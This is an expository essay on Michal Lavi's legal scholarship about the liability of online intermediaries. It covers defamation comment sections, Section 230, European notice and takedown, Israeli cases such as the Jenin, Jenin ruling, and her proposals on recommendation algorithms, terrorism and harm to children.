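# Michal Lavi's work on legal liability for online speech

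## Lavi's career and the legal problem of other people's speech

Michal Lavi is an Israeli legal scholar who writes about tort law and the internet. She studies online intermediaries, which are services such as forums, search engines and social networks that host, organise or spread what other people write. She began with speech torts, the civil wrongs that people commit by expression, mainly defamation, which is an attack on someone's reputation. The obvious person to sue over a defamatory post is its writer, but the writer is often anonymous or has no money, while the service is easy to find and usually solvent. Since her doctorate, Lavi has studied when the service should be liable, extending the question from newspaper comment sections to terrorist propaganda, recommendation algorithms and chatbots.

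Lavi's *Content Providers' Secondary Liability* (2016) opens with a lawyer whom anonymous readers call "a crook" in the comments under a news article about legal malpractice. The same accusation appears on review sites, blogs and social networks. The lawyer, who says it is false and does not know who wrote it, asks the sites to remove it and sues them for libel.

There are decent arguments for and against making the news site pay. Yaron Unger (2015) collected them in *The Liability of Network Intermediaries for Harmful Content*, a Hebrew survey for the legal department of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. One argument for liability is that identifying the commenter takes a complicated court procedure, while the site can delete the comment or bar its author immediately. The site also has more money than the commenter, can spread the cost over its customers, and earns money from the traffic.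 The main argument against is that no site can check everything its users post. If the law makes sites liable for all of it, they will delete too much or close the comments altogether, and small companies will stay out of the business. Some also think it unfair to hold a site's owner responsible for what other people say there.

### From Haifa to the Jabotinsky Center

Lavi earned her doctorate at the University of Haifa's law faculty under Professor Tal Zarsky, with a dissertation titled *Social Context, Law and Technology—Rethinking Intermediaries' Liability for Speech Torts*. According to a Hebrew University page, it focused on the vicarious, contributory and direct liability of online intermediaries. She had the degree by 2016, when the article about the lawyer appeared. The project dates back further, as she thanks in that article the participants of a Haifa symposium on intermediaries'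 liability held in May 2012.

In *Evil Nudges* (2018), Lavi listed herself as a Cheshin postdoctoral fellow at the Hebrew University's law faculty in Jerusalem, with a second attachment to the law programme of the university's cyber security research centre. In the author note to *Do Platforms Kill?* (2020), she listed a postdoctoral fellowship at Haifa, where she had earned her doctorate, and a cyberlaw fellowship at the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Center.

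In *Targeting Children* (2024), Lavi listed two further research fellowships, one at the law school of Zefat Academic College and one at the Hadar Jabotinsky Center for Interdisciplinary Research of Financial Markets, Crises and Technology. By 2025 she was a senior research fellow at the Jabotinsky Center. Hadar Jabotinsky, the center's founder, and Lavi argued in *AI in the Courtroom* (2025) that software should not replace judges or litigators.

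Lavi's book came out in Hebrew in 2018. Its title, which in English would be *Content Intermediaries' Liability for Speech Torts: Social Context, Law and Technology*, is almost identical to the dissertation's. In *Eternal Accountability?* (2025), a Hebrew article on the film "Jenin, Jenin", Lavi cites the book's fourth chapter for her treatment of intermediaries' vicarious liability and distinguishes that subject from her later work on private users who share a defamatory post.

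The 2016 article comes out of Lavi's dissertation and presents its argument in English. Lavi objects that lawmakers pick one rule for the whole internet, whether immunity, removal on request or ordinary negligence, and that any single rule covers too much in some settings and too little in others. She would fit the rule to the social setting. She uses network theory, the branch of sociology that studies who is connected to whom and how closely, to sort online talk into three settings: "freestyle" conversation, peer production (people building something together, such as a body of consumer reviews), and communities that form around deliberation. She then uses the strength of the ties between users as a proxy for what a court would want to know: how badly a defamatory remark is likely to hurt, and whether the group's own norms are likely to reduce or worsen the harm.

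This scheme is attractive because it does not depend on any particular technology, so it should outlast comment sections and blogs. Its weakness is that a judge would find it much harder to establish how close a site's users are to one another than whether the site received a complaint, especially since a large social network holds close friends and total strangers on the same page. Lavi's later articles focus less on ties between users and more on what the company does. By 2018 she was examining website designs that push people towards defamation, and by 2024 algorithms that pick out harmful videos for children.

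### Direct, contributory and vicarious liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrong. If the news site's reporter writes that the lawyer is a crook, or an editor puts the reader's comment in a headline, the site itself has defamed the lawyer. American common law also holds newspapers directly liable for defamatory text written by outsiders, because courts treat a newspaper as having adopted whatever it prints.

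Contributory liability requires that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant helped. Suppose the reader posts the comment, the lawyer complains, and an editor reads the complaint but leaves the comment up. The site didn't write the comment, but it now knows about the wrong and still helps by hosting it. Israel's Supreme Court set out the elements for copyright cases in *Hebrew University v. Schocken* (2011), a dispute over cheap copies of a textbook. According to WILMAP, a database of intermediary law at Stanford, the court required an actual direct infringement, actual knowledge of it, and a substantial contribution to it.

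Vicarious liability depends on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer and does not require the defendant to be at fault. The standard defendant is an employer. If a moderator employed by the site writes "crook" under the article in the course of the job, the company is liable even if nobody in management knew. An anonymous reader is not an employee, so vicarious liability in this strict sense seldom applies to a comment section. Lavi uses the term more loosely. In the abstract of *Eternal Accountability?* she describes a duty to remove defamatory content on notice as, in effect, vicarious liability for the intermediary that fails to comply. Under the definitions above, this looks closer to contributory liability, because it depends on what the intermediary knew and failed to do. Lawyers call both kinds secondary liability, and the label matters less to the defamed lawyer than what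 triggers the duty to pay.

Long before the internet, the law classified businesses that carry other people's words by how much control they had over them. Newspapers and broadcasters chose their content and were liable for it. Distributors, which pass on material that others have published, were liable only if they knew or should have known what was in it. Telephone companies had to carry every call and were not liable for what callers said. Lavi found that none of these categories fit an online comment section. Unlike a telephone company, the site can delete what it carries, and the whole public can read it. A newspaper reads a letter before printing it, whereas a comment usually appears before anyone at the site has seen it. Live radio is more similar, but a comment remains available to search engines after it is posted, while a live broadcast ends.

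### Section 230 and the American immunity

The United States first tried the newspaper analogy, with poor results. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), an unidentified user had defamed an investment firm on a bulletin board of Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy screened parts of its service to keep it fit for families. A New York court reasoned that this screening made Prodigy a publisher, and held it responsible for a message it had not known about. Under that reasoning, the safest course for an online service was to screen nothing.

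Congress reversed the result with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The statute did not specify whether "publisher" included distributors, who at common law became liable once they knew of the defamatory content.

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) settled the question in the companies' favour. An anonymous user posted an advertisement on an America Online message board for shirts glorifying the Oklahoma City bombing and named a man called Zeran as the seller. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that distributors are a kind of publisher, so an intermediary keeps its immunity even if it learns of a post and does nothing. The court's practical reason was that a company facing liability on every complaint would routinely take down controversial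 statements.

So the defamed lawyer loses against the news site in an American court, even if an editor read the complaint and ignored it. Lavi cites later rulings that went further, in which courts found a site immune even though it had refused the original author's request to remove a post.

Some judges have been uncomfortable with this. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that Congress had wanted companies to police themselves, but blanket immunity protects those that make no effort just as much as those that do. This is a strong point against *Zeran*, though it does not answer that court's worry about routine removal. A more productive challenge relies on the statute's phrase about information that someone else provided. A service that helps create unlawful content is no longer dealing only in other people's speech. In the *Roommates.com* litigation, the Ninth Circuit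 refused immunity to a flatmate-matching site for the parts of its service where its own drop-down menus had contributed to the alleged illegality. Much of Lavi's later work argues for denying immunity on this ground in more cases.

### Notice and takedown

The European Union took a middle course in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which a company that hosts other people's content is not liable for it as long as the company does not know that the content is unlawful. Once it knows, it must remove the content promptly or lose this protection. Member states may not order such a company to monitor everything it stores. Lawyers call this arrangement notice and takedown, or a safe harbour. The rules are now part of the Digital Services Act of 2022.

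In Europe, then, the news site isn't liable for the comment until the lawyer complains, but after that it risks liability for as long as the comment stays up. The editor who reads his complaint has no idea whether he is a crook. Deleting one reader's comment does the site almost no harm, while keeping it may lead to a lawsuit over one stranger's opinion of another. A sensible editor therefore deletes the comment, whether it is true or false. Critics of intermediary liability call this a chilling effect, the suppression of lawful speech by fear of liability, and here it can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

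Complying with removal requests has not always protected sites from liability, either. Anonymous readers of Delfi, an Estonian news site, posted defamatory comments about a well-known businessman. Delfi took comments down on request, yet Estonia's Supreme Court held it liable as a publisher. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2013 that the ruling did not violate freedom of expression, and its Grand Chamber agreed in 2015. In 2016 the same court ruled for two Hungarian defendants because the comments in their case were of a different kind.

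Lavi took these decisions as signs that the European safe harbour was eroding. That may put it too strongly, because the human rights court decided only that Estonia was allowed to go as far as it did, not that other countries had to follow. Still, *Delfi* left news sites unsure whether prompt removal would protect them.

England has tried to get claimants to sue the author rather than the website. Since the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence if it did not post the statement. It loses that defence only if the victim cannot identify the author and the site then mishandles the complaint. Canada has no special statute. Its courts apply the old rule for distributors, which requires the site to prove that it neither knew of the defamation nor missed it through carelessness.

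### Israel

Unger divided the world's systems into three models: full liability for intermediaries, as in China and Thailand; a conditional safe harbour, as in most European countries; and broad immunity, as in the United States and Singapore. Israel does not fit neatly into any of them. In 1997 an official committee recommended against holding intermediaries strictly liable and in favour of distinguishing between types of provider, a position close to what Lavi later proposed. The Knesset did not enact these recommendations as a general statute. A bill on electronic commerce that contained a notice-and-takedown rule, first introduced in 2008, stalled. None of the other bills on intermediaries' liability had become law as of Unger's update in June 2018.

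That left the judges with general law. The Defamation Law of 1965 has a provision on distributors that may cover websites, and under it a site is liable only if it knew or should have known of the defamatory content. The other route is negligence, where Unger found the courts split. Some judges impose liability only if the victim complained to the site and expressly asked for removal, the post is unlawful on its face, and the site could have prevented the harm. Others weigh the circumstances of each case, including good faith, the wording of the post and how long it stayed up. The lawyer would much prefer a judge who weighs the circumstances. An editor cannot tell from reading the post that "crook" is false, so the requirement that the post be unlawful on its face could defeat his claim.

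Even the legal standing of notice and takedown was in doubt. The Tel Aviv District Court decided two copyright cases about links on websites in 2011. It held in *ALIS v. Rotter.net* that a site which removes links on notice should have a safe harbour, but it said in *Nav N Go v. Goltzman* that notice and takedown has no legal standing in Israel.

In 2015 the same court heard a case closely resembling Lavi's example. A lawyer named Savir had represented the Israel Bar Association in disciplinary proceedings against another lawyer. Tags on a blog post about the case made it look in Google's results as if Savir had been the one found guilty of misconduct. According to WILMAP's summary, the court held the blog's owner liable and ordered Google to remove search results that were clearly defamatory. In 2025 Lavi wrote that notice and takedown appeared in Israeli rulings as well as in bills, but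 she still recommended that Israel adopt it. She added that removal alone does not compensate the victim, and that Israeli law has no procedure for identifying an anonymous author who might pay compensation.

### Why American law

Lavi's best-known articles are mostly about American statutes, although the legal system in Israel, her home country, is so unsettled. The 2016 article has sections on the United States, Europe and Canada but none on Israel. American journals published her work, first at Fordham and Vanderbilt, then at Harvard, and then at Michigan. *Publish, Share, Re-Tweet, and Repeat* (2021), the Michigan article, proposes slowing the spread of falsehoods and removing them everywhere they have spread.

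The most likely explanation is that the defendants are American companies. People who want damages from Facebook, YouTube or Twitter, including Israelis, often end up in American courts. Lavi cites, for example, a suit that some 20,000 Israelis filed against Facebook in New York in 2015. Such plaintiffs face Section 230 as soon as they sue, so it affects what an Israeli can recover from the largest platforms more than any bill in the Knesset does. Section 230 is also the rule furthest from Lavi's own position that intermediaries should sometimes be liable, which would require little change to Canadian law but a great deal to American law.

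A proposal written for American readers has to overcome the First Amendment as well as Section 230, and the First Amendment would still apply if Congress repealed the statute. Arguments that a European or Israeli court might accept on grounds of dignity or reputation need further justification in the United States.

Lavi writes about Israeli law mainly in her Hebrew articles. In *Influencers*, Lavi (2022) discussed a ruling about Yoav Eliasi, an Israeli influencer who uses the name "the Shadow" and had urged his Facebook followers to give one-star ratings to a food business whose owner's opinions he disliked. In *Eternal Accountability?*, she argues that the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment on "Jenin, Jenin" held a speaker responsible for too much.

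## Defamation repeated online and the "Jenin, Jenin" ruling

In her 2016 scheme for adjusting a website's liability to the ties between its users, Lavi also treats victims who belong to the group separately from those who don't.

If a commenter calls a lawyer a crook under an article on a national news portal, most readers will give the word little weight, because they have never heard of the commenter and will probably never come across him again. Nobody there has much reason to defend the lawyer, either. The same word can do more harm in a forum where the parents of one town have advised each other for years. Members know who wrote it and are inclined to believe it, and they are the people who might have hired the lawyer. If he is a member too, he can answer, and others who know him may make the accuser back down. If he is an outsider, he suffers the harm without this protection. By these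 criteria, the law should be stricter with the forum than with the news portal, and strictest when the forum's members attack an outsider.

Most people would guess the opposite, since the portal is richer and has far more readers. Even if only one in a hundred of those readers believes an anonymous comment, they may outnumber everyone on the forum. A search for the lawyer's name can also show the comment and the forum post side by side to someone who knows nothing about either group.

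*Taking Out of Context* (Lavi, 2017) examines posts that are repeated outside the place where they were written. Online services influence what readers notice and believe by linking to posts, highlighting some of them and writing headlines over them. Lavi distinguishes between passing on everything, passing on a selection and adopting the defamation.

If the news portal picks the "crook" comment out of three hundred and prints it unchanged in a box at the top of the page, readers can see that somebody chose it and may reasonably suppose that the chooser thought it might be true. A headline such as "Readers expose crooked lawyer" presents one stranger's abuse as a finding. A link without commentary can also mislead if it brings an old quarrel to people who take it for news. The tags in the Savir case misled people in a similar way.

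Lavi would tie liability to this breach of context. A service would have a good claim to protection if it spread a post in keeping with its original setting, but a much weaker one if it took the post out of that setting. In the United States, the headline is the easy case because the site wrote it, and Section 230 covers only what others provide. It is much harder to argue that a box or a link is the site's own information. The test is also less precise than it looks, because nearly every repetition reaches some readers the author didn't have in mind.

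### Soliciting defamation: Drucker v. Eliasi

Eliasi, the influencer who called for one-star ratings of a food business, did not write the reviews. Many of the followers who wrote them had never bought anything there. The owner sued both the reviewers and Eliasi, who testified, "In one post I move mountains, I bring tycoons to their knees." In 2020 a magistrate's court cleared Eliasi, treating his post as criticism protected by freedom of expression. The district court reversed that decision in January 2022 and held him liable for soliciting defamation. The Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal that August.

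The ruling relies on section 12 of Israel's Civil Wrongs Ordinance, which makes a person who induces or authorises a wrong liable along with the person who commits it. According to Lavi, someone must have committed the wrong, and the person soliciting it must have intended it or known that it would follow. The solicitation must also have played a serious part in causing the wrong, though it need not have been indispensable. Israeli courts had seldom used the section this way. When they did, the person soliciting the wrong had usually joined in it, deceived somebody or exploited an unequal relationship, as when a man influenced his brother, who was under guardianship, to refuse his wife a religious divorce.

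Lavi welcomes the extension to influencers, who can prompt many strangers to attack one person. Social networks also record who posted what and when, which makes it easier than before to prove what an influencer intended and who acted on it. She still wants courts to define the limits of this liability. She does not favour a stricter standard for defamatory posts that influencers write themselves. She thinks courts should leave influencers' defences unchanged and take their reach into account when setting damages.

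Soliciting defamation is hard to distinguish from calling for a boycott. Eliasi was entitled to criticise the owner's opinions and to tell people to shop elsewhere. But a one-star rating from someone who has never tasted the food falsely implies that they have. If he had only asked his followers to say what they thought of her politics, the case against him would have been weak.

### The film and its three rounds in court

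In *Bakri v. Magnagi* the defendant had made a defamatory film, but nobody showed that he had asked anyone to repeat it. In April 2002, after a suicide bomber killed thirty people at a hotel in Netanya, the Israeli army began an operation that included a battle in the Jenin refugee camp. Twenty-three soldiers and fifty-two Palestinians died there, and about half of the Palestinians were militants. The director Mohammad Bakri went to the camp soon afterwards, interviewed residents and combined their accounts with footage of soldiers and tanks in his film "Jenin, Jenin".

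Israel's film board banned "Jenin, Jenin" as a distorted account presented as a documentary. The Supreme Court lifted the ban in 2003 because it restricted expression disproportionately. A group of soldiers then sued Bakri for libel and lost. The district court found that the film defamed the army's soldiers as a group, but Israeli law does not allow individuals to sue for defamation of a group.

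Nissim Magnagi, a reserve lieutenant colonel, overcame this obstacle because viewers could recognise him. He appears for four seconds of the fifty-minute film, in a scene where an old man says soldiers looted his home. Magnagi first watched the film in 2015. By then a cinematheque and several colleges had screened it four more times, between 2010 and 2012, and someone had uploaded it to YouTube in 2012. No evidence connected Bakri with the upload, but the district court took it into account when it awarded Magnagi 175,000 shekels in 2021. The court also banned the film in Israel and ordered copies confiscated, but it made no order against YouTube, which Magnagi had neither sued nor asked to remove the film.

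In November 2022 all three justices who heard Bakri's appeal agreed that the scene defamed Magnagi, but they disagreed about how far Bakri's responsibility went. Claims of this kind expire after seven years, and the film had opened in 2002. Justices Alex Stein and David Mintz held that the wrong had never stopped, because copies had remained available to the public. Justice Isaac Amit replied that on this view the seven years would never run out while a single copy was available. He treated each later screening as a new publication with its own seven-year period, so Magnagi's claim over those screenings had not expired.

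The same majority held Bakri liable for the YouTube upload. Stein reasoned that Bakri had put the film into circulation and then failed to write to YouTube as the copyright owner and demand its removal, which would have been easy. Mintz added that anyone who releases a film today should expect it to end up on the internet. Amit thought that a person who neither knew of a publication nor agreed to it is not its publisher, although the likelihood that others would copy the film could affect the damages for the original wrong. He would have cut the award to 100,000 shekels and limited the ban to the four seconds in which Magnagi appears. The majority left the award and the ban as they were, and in 2023 the court refused to rehear the case.

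### Lavi's objection to perpetual liability

Lavi agrees that Bakri defamed Magnagi and should pay him. In much of her work she argues for holding more people liable for online defamation, but here she largely sides with Amit and wants to limit the defendant's liability.

Lavi objects to the limitation ruling because a publisher would have to track down every old tape before the seven years could begin. American law avoids this with a single-publication rule, under which one release creates one claim, however many copies people later buy. Under the old English rule, each copy passed to a new reader created a new claim. England abandoned that rule in 2013, but Stein found that Israel still follows it. Lavi prefers the American rule for physical copies, because they become harder to find and people forget them. She would still make the publisher pay the victim again each time he revives the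 defamation.

For this she draws on another 2022 Supreme Court decision, about a student who had defamed a law lecturer in four publications. The court had to decide how many times the lecturer could collect damages without proving loss. It compared the publications' content, timing and audiences, and awarded damages three times because two of the posts were nearly the same. By these criteria, Bakri would owe separate damages for screenings held years apart before different audiences, but nothing further for tapes that stayed in the shops.

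Lavi objects more strongly to the ruling on YouTube. If a stranger's upload counts against the original publisher, an enemy can keep the claim alive indefinitely by reposting the material under a false name. She argues that people who fear this will avoid controversial subjects even when their speech is lawful. She also finds the ruling hard to reconcile with *Shaul v. Nidaily* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that people who share a defamatory post are responsible for sharing it. Pursuing the author first can be practical in such cases, because on some networks deleting the original also deletes copies made with the "share" button, but nothing Bakri could delete would have affected the copy on YouTube.

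Her economic argument is that tort law should put the burden on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. YouTube already has the staff and software to find and remove material, and it can spread the cost over all its users, whereas a film director can do neither. Lavi also rejects the idea that owning the copyright creates a duty to use it, because copyright exists for the owner's benefit. YouTube lets owners leave an unauthorised copy online and collect the advertising money.

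These arguments are convincing against Mintz, whose reasoning would cover almost any upload by anybody, but less so against Stein. Sending a letter to one website takes little effort, and the copyright owner was well placed to do it. Stein also worried that if a single payment settles the matter, a defamer has no reason to remove copies afterwards. Lavi considers even handling complaints about re-uploads impossible for a private person, which is true of a clip that thousands of people have copied, but hardly of one film on one site. A duty limited to copies that the publisher knows about and has the legal power to remove would avoid most of the consequences she fears.

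### Removal orders and unmasking

Lavi would rely on notice and takedown rather than place a duty on Bakri. If a website or search engine refused the victim's removal request, the victim could add that company to the lawsuit so that the judge could order removal. Following a proposal by the legal scholar Elad Peled, she would allow such orders even after the time for claiming damages from the publisher had run out. She reasons that in Israeli law the passage of time generally blocks the lawsuit but doesn't cancel the right behind it. But she would not require intermediaries to search for identical copies automatically, because their software still confuses defamation with satire and parody.

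This would have suited Magnagi's case well, since no order applied to YouTube, where the film was easiest to watch.

Lavi thinks compensation should come from the person who uploaded the material again, but that person is often anonymous. In *Mor v. Barak* (2010) the Supreme Court refused, two to one, to identify an anonymous internet user accused of defamation, because no law set out a procedure for doing so. Lower courts have since found ways around the decision. One held that a scooter-rental company could be required to name a rider who had hit a car. Another ordered a telecommunications company to help identify the source of text messages smearing the prime minister's chief political adviser. In 2023 a Haifa judge declared that fictitious profiles have no freedom of expression, a view Lavi rejects.

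She takes the case for anonymity seriously. People whose opinions are unpopular with their employer or community may say nothing if a complaint is enough to expose them. A false name can also be part of the message or a way to get a fair reading. J. K. Rowling, for example, published as Robert Galbraith to keep her new books apart from Harry Potter. The US Supreme Court has struck down bans on anonymous leaflets. Judges must also rule on unmasking a writer before they hear the writer's defence, so they may expose someone whose accusation is true.

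Lavi therefore starts from a 2022 bill that sets fairly demanding conditions for unmasking anonymous users. The victim must apply to a court in good faith and produce initial evidence of a real concern that the post is defamatory. The user receives notice and can object without revealing a name. Lavi would also have courts consider context, much as in her 2016 article. A throwaway comment under a news story, which few readers believe, gives less reason for unmasking than a detailed Facebook post. In her view, judges should hesitate when the speech is political or the complainant is a public figure, but could apply a looser test to the operators of automated accounts, whose claim to free speech she considers weaker.

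If the Knesset will not enact the whole scheme, Lavi asks for unmasking at least where a court has already found the material defamatory and someone has independently republished it. This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, because unmasking in such cases is unlikely to expose a truthful critic.

She would also protect intermediaries from liability only if they keep their users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. This is a serious drawback, since the records would cover all users, the great majority of whom have defamed no one. Lavi concedes that a user can escape identification by connecting through a public network or through Tor, a browser that hides the connection. The records might not have helped Magnagi either, because he discovered the scene three years after the upload, and YouTube would have had to keep the address all that time.

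## Recommendation algorithms, terrorism and harm to children

People who sue social networks over a terrorist attack usually can't point to the words that did the damage, as a defamed person can. Omar Mateen killed forty-nine people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in June 2016 and pledged allegiance to ISIS on Facebook the same day. He had watched jihadist sermons online since at least 2012, but there was no evidence that he had ever been in direct contact with ISIS. Victims sued Twitter and other companies, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2019 because the link between the companies' services and the shooting was too remote.

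In *Do Platforms Kill?*, Lavi works out what such plaintiffs should be able to recover. Her answer depends on what the platform did. Hosting means storing posts and giving every user the same tools, such as hashtags or a share of advertising revenue. Moderation means enforcing the platform's own rules about what may stay up. Algorithmic targeting means automatically choosing posts, contacts and advertisements for each user from data about that user.

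She proposes no new duties for hosting. ISIS recruiters have attached their messages to World Cup hashtags, but anyone can use those hashtags. She also puts revenue sharing in this category, which is odd because YouTube pays only account holders whom Google has approved, and paying a terrorist group looks much more like the support that American anti-terrorism law forbids than storing its videos does. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Ninth Circuit later held that Section 230 barred every claim except the one about shared revenue. That claim failed anyway because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support it.

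For moderation, Lavi proposes notice and takedown. Facebook at first refused to remove a page called "Stab Israelis", against its own rules, and removed it only after an Israeli newspaper reported on it. Under her rule, a company that knowingly leaves up unprotected terrorist speech, or the account of a member of an officially designated terrorist group, would lose its Section 230 immunity. Plaintiffs would still have to prove their case before the company had to pay. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court has protected advocacy of violence unless it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Lavi would not require imminence for removal, so she treats as unprotected some speech that American courts protect.

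Lavi is strictest about targeting. She would require platforms to take reasonable care, when designing a recommendation system, to keep it from promoting incitement or introducing users to terrorists. Platforms could reduce their legal risk by joining a voluntary programme, which would exclude sites devoted to incitement. Members would adopt safety standards that experts review every year, block unlawful recommendations in advance or monitor for them, let the public report failures, and explain to regulators how their algorithms select content. In return, they would be liable only if they knew of an unlawful recommendation, or of the faulty code behind it, and did nothing.

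Lavi thinks platforms should pay the full cost of an attack only in rare cases, such as when a company knows of a post giving the date and place of a planned attack and neither removes nor reports it. Otherwise, she would borrow the loss-of-chance doctrine, which some American courts apply when a doctor's negligence has reduced a patient's chance of recovery. If a court found a 10% probability that a platform's wrongdoing led to an attack, the victims would recover 10% of their losses. Courts in medical cases can use survival statistics to estimate the lost chance, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a recommended video leads a viewer to kill.

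*Targeting Exceptions* (Lavi, 2021), a Fordham law journal article, applies the same method to political falsehoods. It starts with Donald Trump's claim in May 2020 that postal voting would be fraudulent. Twitter attached a link to the facts, while Facebook left the claim unlabelled. Lavi treats targeted advertising as a separate role and again matches liability to the role. She would also require platforms to disclose how they moderate content and to assess the risks of their algorithms. Requiring disclosure is easier to defend than requiring platforms to remove political falsehoods, because most are lawful in the United States.

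### Taamneh and Gonzalez

The Supreme Court considered recommendation algorithms in 2023. The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, had sued Twitter for aiding and abetting terrorism, arguing that its recommendations were active help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* the Court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any post with the users likely to view it. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American who died in the Paris attacks of November 2015, had brought a very similar claim against Google. The Court sent that case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Taamneh*, without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

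*Taamneh* weakens the most original part of Lavi's scheme. She had excused hosting because the platform treats terrorists like everybody else, and the Court excused targeting for the same reason. In *Targeting Children*, Lavi replies that Thomas considered the algorithms only once they were "up and running" and ignored the stage at which engineers designed them. She adds that recommending a video is an act by the company, whereas the Court treated it as a failure to act. She is also right that the ruling interprets a statute about knowingly helping terrorists, so it doesn't settle what a company owes under ordinary negligence law.

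But the Court also worried that, on the plaintiffs' theory, the victims of any ISIS attack anywhere could have sued Twitter. That worry applies to negligence as well. Lavi's loss-of-chance rule might let many of those victims sue for smaller sums.

### Herndon v. Netflix

Lavi's argument for liability is more promising for harm to children than for terrorism, because the child who receives the recommendation is also the one harmed, and no independent criminal causes the harm.

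On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a high-school student who kills herself and leaves tapes explaining her reasons. Bella Herndon watched the first season and took her own life days before her sixteenth birthday. Her father sued in 2021 on behalf of her estate and others in a similar position. He alleged that Netflix had used its data on individual viewers to steer children towards the series, although experts had warned the company of the danger. He did not base the claim on Netflix making and showing the series.

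In January 2022 a federal court in California dismissed the suit. It held that the claim arose from "the creation and dissemination" of the show, which is protected activity, and that Netflix owed the family no duty of care. Lavi objects that the court ignored the targeting. As she discloses in *Targeting Children*, she submitted an amicus brief (an argument from someone who is not a party to the case) supporting the family's appeal. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in February 2024 without addressing her argument, because the father had sued more than four years after his daughter's death, past the two-year limit.

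The evidence about the show is weaker than *Targeting Children* suggests. Lavi cites Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues' finding that suicides among Americans aged ten to seventeen rose by 28.9% in the month after the release. They used an interrupted time series, which projects earlier rates forward and compares the projection with what happened. This method can't show whether the young people who died had seen the series, let alone whether Netflix had recommended it to them. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data in 2020, allowing for the national trend and for the correlation between successive months. He found that the rise among boys in April was no greater than the rise in March, before the show could have had any effect, and that a small rise among girls was not statistically significant. Lavi also writes that the National Institute of Mental Health attributed the increase to the show, but the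 title of the press release she cites uses only the words "associated with".

### The argument of *Targeting Children*

Lavi begins by distinguishing between storing a video and sending it to someone. Chase Nasca, who took his own life at sixteen in February 2022, had used TikTok to search for things unrelated to suicide. His parents allege that the company nevertheless sent him more than 1,000 videos about suicide, hopelessness and self-harm.

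Her next premise is that targeting changes the context of the content, which extends her 2017 argument about websites taking posts out of context. A child who keeps receiving the same kind of video without asking for it may come to think it is normal or assume that the platform approves of it. Lavi concludes that targeting adds to any harm the video would do by itself. She cites Ysabel Gerrard of the University of Sheffield, who used search terms that could relate to dieting and began to receive recommendations for videos promoting eating disorders. The example shows that such a system can make these recommendations, but not how often children receive them. Many of Lavi's other examples are allegations made in lawsuits.

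She then argues that children are especially susceptible because they are more impulsive than adults, give more weight to their peers and are worse at judging what they see. She has proposed disclosure as a remedy for commercial manipulation of adults, but a young child won't understand a disclosure. Her age limit is eighteen, the usual legal threshold, although according to one article she cites, the part of the brain responsible for impulse control is not fully developed before twenty-five.

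Lavi argues that lawful material can become a legal problem when a company directs it at children. She cites state restrictions on alcohol advertising and *FCC v. Pacifica* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let a regulator penalise a radio station for broadcasting profanity that children might hear. The Court refused to extend its reasoning about broadcasting to the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), but Lavi answers that the internet has changed since then. She also cites a New York judgment against handgun manufacturers for careless marketing, which is a poor precedent because an appeals court vacated it in 2001.

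*Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) is much more useful to Lavi. The plaintiffs blamed a crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling. Georgia's Supreme Court held that the company owed a duty of care in designing its product and could reasonably have foreseen the risk. Lavi would apply the same duty to recommendation systems.

The duty she proposes is stricter than the word "negligence" implies:

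- A company breaches it by targeting algorithmic recommendations at anyone under eighteen, whatever the recommendations contain.
- A company that wants to target adults must verify ages, and adults must opt in. Anyone who does not verify can still use the site, but without recommendations.
- Users would submit an identity document or verify through a third party, and the company would have to delete the documents or secure them. Lavi prefers this to software that guesses ages from behaviour.
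- Children and their families could sue if a child received recommendations of harmful content, acted on them, and suffered severe bodily harm or died.

Liability for negligence normally depends on whether the defendant took reasonable precautions. Under Lavi's proposal, the targeting itself is the breach, so filtering recommendations carefully would not be a defense. Lavi chose a complete ban partly to avoid having to define "harmful content", but a court would still have to decide whether the content was harmful before it could award anything. The ban would also stop a platform from recommending algebra lessons to a fourteen-year-old who likes algebra.

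### Three objections

Lavi argues that people control a recommendation system even if, as a company may say, a learning algorithm rather than an employee chose the video and its choices are hard to predict. People decide whether to run the system at all, what it should aim for and which results it may not produce. She mentions that Apple built Siri to sidestep medical and legal questions. The majority took the opposing view in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about Hamas attacks in Israel. It held that Facebook was not a developer of Hamas's content, because its algorithms were neutral and merely displayed other people's posts to users. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented because the plaintiffs were suing over the connections Facebook had made between people. Lavi clearly has the better argument on the narrow question of control, since any company can switch off recommendations for an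 account it knows to be a child's. It is harder to say how many failures a court should tolerate from a system that screens out most harmful videos, and she leaves that to a weighing of costs and benefits.

Causation is a much more serious problem. Many children received recommendations for *13 Reasons Why*, and nearly all of them came to no such harm. Lavi replies that platforms keep detailed records, so a court can establish whether a child searched for a video or the algorithm supplied it. Where the effect remains uncertain, she would again award damages in proportion to the probability that the targeting caused the harm. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a prominent critic of such proposals, has questioned the causal link in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a dangerous dare. Platform records don't fully resolve that question. When a depressed teenager lingers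 over depressing videos, the algorithm sends more, and the records look much the same whether the videos worsened the depression or merely followed it.

The Netflix figures show how hard it would be to set the award. If the 28.9% estimate were right, about 22 of every 100 suicides in that age group in April 2017 would have been additional deaths (28.9 divided by 128.9). A court that knew nothing else about a case might then award the family 22% of its loss. If Romer's analysis is right, the share could be close to zero. Both estimates also concern the show's release, while the family's complaint was about Netflix's recommendations.

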